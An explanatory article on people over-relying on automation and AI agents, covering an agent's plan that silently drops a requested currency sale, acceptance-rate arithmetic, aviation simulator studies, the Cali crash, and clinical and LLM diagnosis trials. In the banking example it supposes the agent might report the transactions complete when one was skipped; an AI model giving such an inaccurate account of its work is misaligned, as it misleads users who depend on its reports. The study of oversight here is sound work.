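# Over-reliance on AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks

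## What over-reliance is and where a user meets an agent's work

Automation is technology that takes over part of a person's work by selecting data, making decisions or controlling a process. Because it sometimes fails, organisations often make a person responsible for noticing failures. Over-reliance occurs when that person accepts a wrong output or action although a feasible check would have shown the error. For example, a shopper over-relies on a self-service till when she pays a total that includes one item twice while the itemised list is on the screen in front of her.

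Much of the early research on over-reliance dealt with aviation, and later work covered medicine and other fields. The problem now also affects users of AI agents, which are AI systems that work towards a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. An agent may book a trip, move money between accounts or rewrite a program.

Over-reliance can have grave consequences even with simple software. A faulty accounting system at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution for embezzlement of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts that people accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, and preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

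### Errors and the habits behind them

A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation. A writer commits one when she lets a spelling checker change a surname she had spelled correctly. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. The same writer makes one when she leaves "form" where she meant "from" because no red line appeared under the word.

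Two habits make such errors more likely. Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself, as when a driver turns where the navigation device directs without reading the road sign. Complacency is monitoring automation less closely than its reliability warrants. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, described his own complacency in a 2016 email, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, after testing the company's driver-assistance system. He had been absorbed in emails and calls, and wrote, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits".

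Researchers use these terms differently. Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which makes it nearly synonymous with over-reliance. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance "misuse" and named monitoring failures and decision biases as possible results. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) notes that researchers had typically treated complacency and automation bias separately, and offers one model for both. Under any of these terms, the habit of over-relying on a system is distinct from the errors it can lead to. A complacent driver may get home safely because the system happened not to fail that day, and a careful driver may still miss a fault.

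### Trust and reliance

Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude that influences it. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and that intention leads to use if circumstances allow.

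Trust does not always determine whether a person relies on a system. An operator may trust a system and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, that a person with little trust in a system may have to rely on it anyway.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Overtrust encourages over-reliance, but users can also over-rely without it, as when someone doubts an agent but clicks "approve" anyway because they are in a hurry. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot show whether people over-rely. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which collected ratings such as trust or confidence alongside behaviour,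 and concluded that such ratings do not necessarily reveal whether reliance was appropriate.

### When delegation is sensible

People use automation to save effort, and they would save none if they checked everything. Relying on a machine is a fault only under certain conditions. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) classifies cases by whether an AI's advice is better than, similar to or worse than what the person would have decided alone. A person who follows worse advice is over-reliant, while one who rejects better advice, such as a doctor who dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis, is under-reliant. Under-reliance also has a long history. Lee and See cite paper mills where operators undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

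This standard fits advice better than it fits agents, because people often give an agent work they could not do themselves. A user who cannot program will never outperform a coding agent, so by that comparison she could never over-rely on one. The requirement of a feasible check covers her case, because she can press the button the code was meant to fix and see whether it works, even though she cannot judge the code. She has over-relied if she skips that check and passes on a broken program, but not if nobody in her position could have found the fault.

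Researchers disagree about whether a user who accepts everything from a system that is nearly always right is relying on it appropriately. Raees and Papangelis say no, even though the results are good, because the user is merely complying. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes other researchers who judge reliance by whether the person and AI together do better than the person alone. For low-stakes, reversible tasks, the second approach seems more sensible. Its weakness is that a user who never checks cannot notice when the system gets worse or is given a task it handles badly.

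### How an agent carries out a task

Many current agents use a language model, a program that produces text, to choose their actions. The user states a goal. Some agents then write a full plan before acting, while others plan as they go. To carry out a step, the model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names one available function, such as "buy currency", and gives details such as the amount. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next call. When the model judges the work complete, it writes a report for the user.

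A decision aid recommends or warns and leaves the action to a person, whereas an agent may already have moved money by the time the user reads about it.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, give an example small enough to follow from beginning to end, taken from an experiment with simulated banking tools. A user supplies account details and asks for two transactions:

- buy 10,000 euros with US dollars;
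- sell 5,000 US dollars for euros.

The agent's plan has two main steps. Step 1 is to log in to the account. Step 2, "conduct foreign exchange transactions", covers both a purchase and a sale, each with sub-steps that end in confirming success. In this design, however, the agent makes exactly one tool call for each main step, so it logs in, buys 10,000 euros, and stops without selling the dollars. If the user had split step 2 in two, the agent could have made both transactions.

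### Four points at which a user can catch an error

The user can first catch a mistake when deciding whether to accept the plan. In the currency example, the plan covers everything the user asked for, so a quick comparison with the request shows nothing missing. The flaw is that two transactions share one main step, and each step produces only one action. Only a user who knows this rule has reason to object, and He and colleagues explained it to their participants in a tutorial.

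Some agents also show permission prompts, which are requests for the user to allow a single action before the agent takes it. Here the prompt would show a purchase of 10,000 euros, with the right account and the right currencies. The action is correct, and a user who judges it in isolation should allow it. She would find the clue only by comparing the call with the step it is supposed to complete, because the call contains only one of the step's two transactions.

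A user can also watch the run without stopping it. Under auto-approve, a setting in which the agent acts without asking about each action, this is the main chance to intervene during the work. The log would show a login, then a purchase, then the end of the run, with no error message because no action failed. To catch the problem, the user has to expect a second transaction and notice that it is missing. In the study by He and colleagues, users at this stage could not change the plan or add a step, so a user who noticed the missing transaction could not have added it.

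Finally, the user can judge the finished result. The agent might well report that the currency transactions are complete, but the account history would show one purchase and no sale, and the 5,000 dollars would still be there. To notice this, the user doesn't need to know how the agent works. She only needs to look at the account and remember what she asked for. But by then the agent has already acted. She can still sell the dollars herself, perhaps at a different rate, but a wrong payment to a stranger would be harder to undo.

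Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four forms of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, monitoring it live and reviewing its output afterwards. Setting limits, which includes listing files the agent must never delete, prevents errors more than it catches them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

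All these schemes rely on the user having attention to spare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that she must simultaneously pursue her own goal, grant permissions, judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and keep in mind the plan, the agent's current state and what it has already done. The paper argues that current interfaces do not support this load. The load is light in the currency example, which has two steps and two calls, but even there a user who watches the run will not notice the missing sale unless she keeps the request or the plan in mind.

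### How to measure over-reliance

Researchers measure over-reliance as the share of a system's wrong outputs that the user accepts. This figure should be read alongside the share of correct outputs the user accepts. A user who relies on the system well accepts few of the wrong outputs and most of the correct ones. If both shares are low, the user is rejecting good work along with bad.

The simpler measure is the overall acceptance rate, which ignores whether the system was right. Eight of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review report a version of it, usually alongside other measures. A high acceptance rate alone does not prove over-reliance, as the following invented example shows. Three users each review 100 actions. Ana and Ben use the same agent, and Carla uses a more reliable one.

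| User | Right actions accepted | Wrong actions accepted | Overall acceptance | Acceptance when the agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 92% | 20% |
| Ben | 82 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 92% | 100% |
| Carla | 99 of 99 | 0 of 1 | 99% | 0% |

Ana and Ben accept the agent's actions at the same overall rate. Ana catches eight errors in ten, while Ben catches none and rejects eight good actions. Carla accepts more than either of them and lets no errors through.

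The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *e* be the error base rate, the share of the agent's actions that are wrong. Then:

overall acceptance = (1 − *e*) × acceptance when right + *e* × acceptance when wrong

If an agent errs 10% of the time, the overall rate for a user who catches every error differs by only ten percentage points from the rate for a user who catches none. If it errs 1% of the time, the difference is one point. A real product's approval rate is an overall rate of this kind, so a high one may reflect careless users, a good agent or both.

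Carla's perfect record is based on only one wrong action by the agent, which is too little to judge her by. A more reliable agent makes fewer natural errors to measure. Experimenters can plant errors instead, and *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* suggests artificially changing whether the AI or the person performs better.

A finer measure takes into account what the person would have done alone. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice, then gave a final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only where the first answer was correct, the advice was wrong and the person switched. This excludes cases where both the person and the AI were wrong from the start, which a simple count of accepted errors would include, because the advice did not replace a correct answer. Users of agents seldom produce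 a first answer, because they delegate the task to avoid doing it themselves. A study of agents can show that people accepted wrong work, but it needs a comparison group working without the agent to show that they would have done better alone.

Counting accepted actions can also miss an agent's omissions. In the currency example, the user may approve two correct tool calls, the login and the purchase, while the agent leaves half of her request undone. The researcher will count this error only by also scoring her acceptance of the plan and of the finished result.

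## How pilots miss what the automation missed

Airliners carry computers that fly a programmed route, monitor the engines and warn the crew of faults. In the 1990s, researchers used flight simulators to find out what people do when such systems fail. They could introduce a failure at a chosen moment, leave the evidence of it visible on the instruments, and count how many people noticed.

### A false fire warning

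In an experiment published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots who were used to "glass cockpits", which show flight information on computer screens instead of dials. Some failures came with no alert, so a pilot who waited for one would miss the failure, which is called an omission error. The pilots also received a message reporting an engine fire while the other engine indications stayed normal. Every pilot who received that message shut the engine down, which halves the thrust on a twin-engined aircraft.

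When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. A pilot may have looked at the engine instruments and seen what he expected to see, in which case telling him to check more would not help. Or he may never have looked, and formed the false memory afterwards. Interviews cannot reliably show whether a pilot checked.

All of these pilots flew with automation. The experiment therefore could not show whether they would have missed the same events without it.

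### The same events with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who did not. Eighty students flew a simple simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right.

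The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, reports that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Any button press counted as noticing, even the wrong one, so the difference was in attention, not skill. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

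Yet the aid improved performance overall. The table shows the average number of events that students handled correctly. The figure for unaided students on the six events with wrong instructions was calculated by subtraction from Skitka's totals.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
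| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid raised a student's chance of responding correctly by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by more than 50 when it was wrong. It helped overall because it was right 88 times in 100. If students had behaved the same way at any error rate, the advantage would have disappeared once the aid was wrong on about one event in five. This calculation treats all events as equally important, but in a cockpit one missed fault can outweigh many prompt responses. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the students' results as an alarm about modern cockpit design. The failures justify some alarm, but removing the aid would have made overall performance worse.

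The students relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated how reliable it was. They guessed that it announced 81% of events and that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when both figures were 94%.

Students who take part for course credit have less training than pilots and less to lose. But professionals can also act on a wrong alert, as the false fire warning shows, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that complacency and automation bias occur in both experts and novices. The percentages depend on the task and on how often the aid fails, so the students' miss rate of 41% is not a reliable estimate of the share of unannounced faults that an airline crew would miss.

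### Automation that fails at a steady rate

The students' aid was equally reliable throughout. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had already asked whether people notice more failures when reliability changes. Forty people flew a PC-based simulator for four sessions of 30 minutes. They had three tasks:

- steering by hand;
- managing the fuel;
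- overseeing automation that watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions.

Normally the automation detected malfunctions and dealt with them. When it missed one, the participant had to notice the abnormal reading and respond. The researchers set the automation's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, to either 87.5% or 56.25%. It stayed at one level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

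After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, while people whose automation varied in reliability caught about 82%. The constant condition included automation that was always poor, so people stopped noticing failures partly because the reliability was steady, not just because the automation had a good record.

In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the automation. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So they could see the failures, and missed them only when steering and managing fuel competed for their attention. A later section examines this cause.

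Even at the high setting, this automation missed one malfunction in eight, so participants had frequent reminders to watch. Flight systems and many everyday tools fail far less often, and most users of reliable automation do not get such reminders. The experiment shows that steady automation can reduce detection within half an hour, but it does not show what happens over months in which almost nothing goes wrong.

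### When the computer proposes the route

Watching for a fault is a different job from judging a proposal. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how airline pilots judge a route that a computer proposes, the closest early parallel to accepting an agent's plan. The 30 pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each pilot decided what the aircraft should do in four cases where bad weather lay ahead.

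The researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions of a planning program:

- **Sketching.** The pilot drew a route on a map, point by point, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- **On request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic.** The pilot had all of these tools, but the computer opened each case with a suggested route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

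In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way, and every pilot went north of it. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version and nine of the ten with the on-request version took the computer's exact route. Only two of the ten who sketched chose it, and six went further from the storm. All of these routes were reasonable. To draw a route, the pilots who sketched had to decide where to turn south again, so they zoomed in and could see how close the shorter path came to the storm. They then asked themselves what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who received a finished route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine, so this question didn't come up.

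The computer clearly helped in the second case. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south of a storm, into headwinds, and used about 3% more fuel than they would have on the northern route. Three sketching pilots had not looked at the wind display. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north.

The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with storms scattered over a wide area, was designed to make the program suggest a poor route. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. A western route was safer. One sketching pilot, three pilots with the on-request version and four with the automatic version chose the eastern route.

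*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one, and Layton and colleagues give no significance test for it. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, a gap at least this large would appear about three times in ten even if the designs made no difference. The third case alone therefore does not prove that automatic suggestions cause bad choices. It is more persuasive alongside the first case, where the difference was too large to attribute to chance, and what the pilots said as they worked.

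Their comments also show that the pilots with the automatic version did not simply accept the computer's suggestion. Nine of the ten explored more than one general direction in the third case, compared with five of the sketching pilots. Several produced the western route themselves but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. Finding no other option, they went back to the computer's suggestion without considering how the storms beside it might develop. One later said he preferred the western route to the one he had selected.

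These pilots over-relied by the definition used so far, because a feasible check would have exposed the poor route. But they did a good deal of checking, looking for faults in their own alternative while keeping the automation's suggestion as the fallback.

Having pilots plan routes themselves did not solve the problem. One pilot who sketched a route chose the same poor eastern one without any suggestion from the computer, by picking each point separately and never comparing whole routes. Another went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Layton and colleagues proposed instead that the computer offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose. They warned that pilots might then fixate on the offered routes and overlook a better one.

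*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes a repeat of the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights. Drawing on both groups, Smith (1997) concluded in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* that a recommendation shown while people are still working out the problem affects how they see the situation as well as which option they pick. If the recommendation is poor, leaving the final decision to a person is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

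### A second crew member

Airliners have two pilots, so each might catch what the other misses. Skitka tested this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, using the same simulator and six errors of each kind. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

Adding a second person made no measurable difference. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs did not come close to that rate, so both members were probably missing the same events, perhaps because both were busy or because each relied on the other to watch. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also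 reported in 2000 that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make either kind of error.

Professional crews train together and have set procedures for checking each other, which the student pairs lacked. Kathleen Mosier's team at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a companion study with pilots, published in 2001, and found that two-person crews made these errors too. However, as Skitka notes, no pilots in that study flew alone. The study therefore cannot show whether a second pilot reduces the errors.

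### The accident near Cali

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 hit a mountain while descending at night towards Cali, Colombia. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people aboard. Colombia's civil aviation authority, Aeronáutica Civil, reconstructed the events in its accident report.

The controller offered the crew a more direct approach than the one they had prepared, and they accepted, which left them little time. The new approach led past a radio beacon called Rozo, marked "R" on their chart. One of the pilots entered "R" into the flight computer, but the computer's database listed Rozo under its full name, and the pilot selected another beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá and more than 100 miles away. The aircraft turned left towards Romeo, out of the valley that led to Cali. When the crew noticed, they turned back, but they had continued to descend, and mountains now lay between them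 and the valley.

The computer had worked as designed. It carried out a wrong instruction and raised no alarm, because an aircraft can legitimately fly to Romeo. The screen showed the new course before the pilot confirmed it, and the airline's procedures required him to verify the entry and get the other pilot's agreement first. Under time pressure, he did neither, and the other pilot did not check the course either.

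The investigators listed among the probable causes the crew's inadequate use of automation, their failure to abandon the approach, and their failure to return to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. They also faulted the computer's design, because its database used different names from the charts and its display dropped the points in between when the crew ordered a direct course. Blaming the accident on over-reliance is accurate but incomplete, since the crew might have landed safely if they had not been in a hurry and the names had matched.

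### Does complacency explain anything?

An investigator can call a crew complacent after any accident in which the crew missed a signal. If the missed signal is the only evidence of complacency, the explanation is circular. It also depends on hindsight, because other crews may have monitored their instruments no more closely on thousands of flights where nothing failed.

Alberdi (2009) makes a related criticism of the term "over-reliance". The term implies that the user's attitude is at fault, so organisations respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. Layton and colleagues called it a shallow label for similar reasons. In their first case, they could trace the pilots' behaviour to a specific cause, which was that pilots had to look closely at the storm to draw a route but not to receive one.

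The experiments avoid the circularity because the researchers decided in advance who would have an aid and how reliable it would be. Students with an aid missed 13 times as many unannounced events as students without one, so the aid changed their behaviour, whatever the change is called. The second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues strengthens the point, since people who could easily detect the failures on their own stopped detecting them when they had other work.

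A missed failure does not show how closely someone was monitoring. Suppose a pilot watches five instruments, one of which almost never needs attention. It would be sensible for her to look at that one least often, and she will sometimes miss a fault there. Before calling her complacent, a researcher must work out how often she should have looked and record how often she did.

Parasuraman and Manzey address this difficulty in their 2010 review. They treat complacency as a product of how people divide attention between competing tasks rather than a character flaw, and they draw on studies that tracked people's eye movements or recorded which data they opened before accepting a computer's diagnosis. Such measures can reveal, before any failure occurs, that someone has looked at too little information. But they would not have caught every pilot in the flight-planning study. Several of those who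 accepted the poor route had looked at plenty of data but had not questioned the forecast.

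## How clinicians follow wrong advice from decision support

Clinical decision support is software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. It may warn a doctor that two drugs interact, mark a suspicious area on an X-ray or suggest a diagnosis. These systems are not agents. Some medical experiments compare how people do the same kind of task with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. They show how often people follow wrong advice and how much damage it does.

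### Alerts in electronic prescribing

Many doctors order medicines on a computer that displays an alert when a prescription looks unsafe. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when the alerts are wrong by asking 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients.

Each patient had a list of three or eight medicines. One was dangerous for that patient and the rest were safe. Students had to leave out any prescription they thought was an error. They could look up every medicine in a standard drug reference built into the system, and the researchers told them to always do so because the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong.

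Every student worked through three cases under each of three conditions:

- **No support.** The software checked nothing, and the students knew this.
- **Correct support.** An alert appeared for the dangerous prescription and for nothing else.
- **Incorrect support.** No alert appeared for the dangerous prescription, and a false alert appeared for a safe one.

| | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
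|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prescriptions missed | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Safe medicine wrongly withheld | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| Prescribing errors of all kinds | 320 | 132 | 597 |
| Cases analysed | 324 | 338 | 356 |

Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Both figures compare total errors with the 320 that students made without support. The totals include mistakes unrelated to the alerts, such as copying a dose wrongly. They also come from different numbers of cases, because the researchers excluded some in which a planned interruption had not occurred. Per case, incorrect support raised errors by about 70%. This figure also depends on the study's design, since each case with incorrect support contained two faults, a missing alert and a false one.

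The effect of a missing alert is easier to isolate. Students missed 49.1% of dangerous prescriptions when they had no decision support and 77.8% when they had decision support that failed to flag them. In both conditions they had the same patient notes and drug reference, and no alert pointed to the danger, but the students with decision support expected the software to warn them.

Students overrode some correct alerts, often because the patient regularly took the medicine, and so missed 8.3% of the dangerous prescriptions even with correct support. Some students therefore had trouble recognising when the software was right, as well as when it was wrong.

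Longer lists and interruptions made no difference to over-reliance. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the long cases were not much harder than the short ones, since students working alone missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions in both. The students also had little experience of prescribing and could not harm real patients, so the rates may not apply to practising doctors. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of real patients in whom a computer had wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

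### How accurate an aid has to be

Like the aid in Skitka's flight simulator, prescribing alerts can cause new errors and still reduce the total. Error rates from the prescribing experiment can be used to calculate how accurate the alerts must be to do this. Counting only missed dangers and wrongly withheld medicines, students made 56.5 errors per 100 cases without support, 13.6 with correct support and 142.1 with incorrect support. The last figure exceeds 100 because students could make both errors in the same case.

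Suppose doctors who behave like these students handle 1,000 similar cases, and the software is wrong in 100 of them. In the 900 cases where it is right, they make about 122 errors with the software, compared with 508 without it. In the 100 cases where it is wrong, they make about 142 errors, compared with 56. Total errors fall from about 565 to 265, but some patients are harmed who would have been safe without the software.

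The benefit shrinks as the software gets worse:

| Cases in which the software is wrong | Errors per 1,000 cases | Change from working without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 136 | −429 |
| 10% | 265 | −300 |
| 20% | 393 | −172 |
| 33.4% | 565 | 0 |
| 40% | 650 | +85 |

The break-even point follows from two quantities. Let *b* be the number of errors the software prevents per case when it is right, and *h* the number it adds per case when it is wrong. Then:

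break-even share of wrong cases = *b* / (*b* + *h*) = 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.86) = about one third

Wrong advice adds twice as many errors per case as correct advice prevents, so the software has to be right at least twice as often as it is wrong to avoid increasing errors overall.

This result treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If only missed dangers matter, the software remains useful until it is wrong in 59% of cases. If only wrongly withheld medicines matter, it becomes harmful once it is wrong in about 4% of cases, because correct alerts hardly reduced that error and false alerts greatly increased it. A hospital therefore has to decide how much each kind of error matters before it can say how accurate the software must be.

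The calculation also overstates the software's benefit, because every case in the experiment contained a dangerous prescription. Most real prescriptions are sound, so alerts have fewer errors to prevent, but false alerts can still lead doctors to withhold something a patient needs. The real break-even point would therefore be lower.

Finally, the table assumes that people react to wrong advice in the same way however rare it is, but doctors might check less as software improves. If they accepted every mistake from software that is wrong in 1% of cases, the total would be 155 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 149, still far below 565. However, every software mistake would then reach the patient, and one of the nine errors in the experiment was potentially lethal.

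### Wrong suggestions in breast screening

Students may follow wrong advice because they know too little to dispute it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience makes radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, less likely to follow such advice. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next.

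The researchers chose a category to suggest for each image and presented the suggestions as coming from an AI system. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

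| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. The very experienced group had only five people, so the exact figure is uncertain.

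The researchers deliberately set a high error rate, with 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors and that no patient depended on the readings. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists can be susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate the effect in routine screening. The effect there could be smaller, because radiologists have patients to protect, or larger, because they see fewer mistakes that might put them on their guard.

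The fall of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists also overstates the damage. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared the results with those of radiologists working without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Correct suggestions probably helped produce the 79.7% accuracy, and nobody knows how many of the 12 misleading cases the radiologists would have got right alone.

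Sánchez describes a smaller experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This drop of 32 percentage points is close to the effect of a missing alert in the prescribing experiment, though this test also contained an unusually large number of AI errors.

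Some of this deference may have little to do with machines, since unsure doctors may rely on whatever advice they have. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

AI support may still help in practice. MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to reading with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and had 44% less reading to do with AI. If they had been missing many cancers that the AI did not mark, more cancers should have come to light in the AI group before the next screening, but the rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. However, a trial like MASAI measures the net effect and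 cannot show how many cancers radiologists overlooked because the AI had not marked them. Sánchez adds that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect benefits but seldom large enough to detect harms.

### Doctors who consult a language model

A language model can suggest a diagnosis for a whole case and give reasons for it. Checking such an answer takes more work than looking again at a marked spot on an image.

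Access to a good model does not guarantee better decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Doctors trained to use language models have gained more from them. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) reports a trial in which 58 such doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed up to six written cases. Those with a model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who consulted it, so they probably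 rejected or overlooked some good advice.

The researchers in that trial and in Goh's did not alter the model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial that tested how doctors' diagnoses are affected when some of the advice is wrong. The 44 participants, also doctors in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted for three of the six cases.

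Doctors given unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and doctors given recommendations with errors added in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the groups scored equally on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. According to the journal digest NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors.

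Twenty hours of training therefore did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. The training may still have helped, but, as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show that partly wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) summarises evidence on that point from a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them more accurate, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without any.

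Another drawback of planted errors is that a researcher may write one that no model would make, or one that is easier or harder to spot than a natural mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) instead used mistakes the AI made on its own. Thirteen Spanish family doctors had a 30-minute introduction to an assistant built on GPT-4o, then held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of these, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, the doctors had no assistance, but the researchers still recorded what the assistant would have suggested.

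With the assistant, the doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. When its main suggestion was wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. The doctors therefore often made the same mistake unprompted, presumably because the same cases were misleading for people too. The 17-point difference may reflect over-reliance, but with so few cases it was not statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, and doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, as they might in a real surgery.

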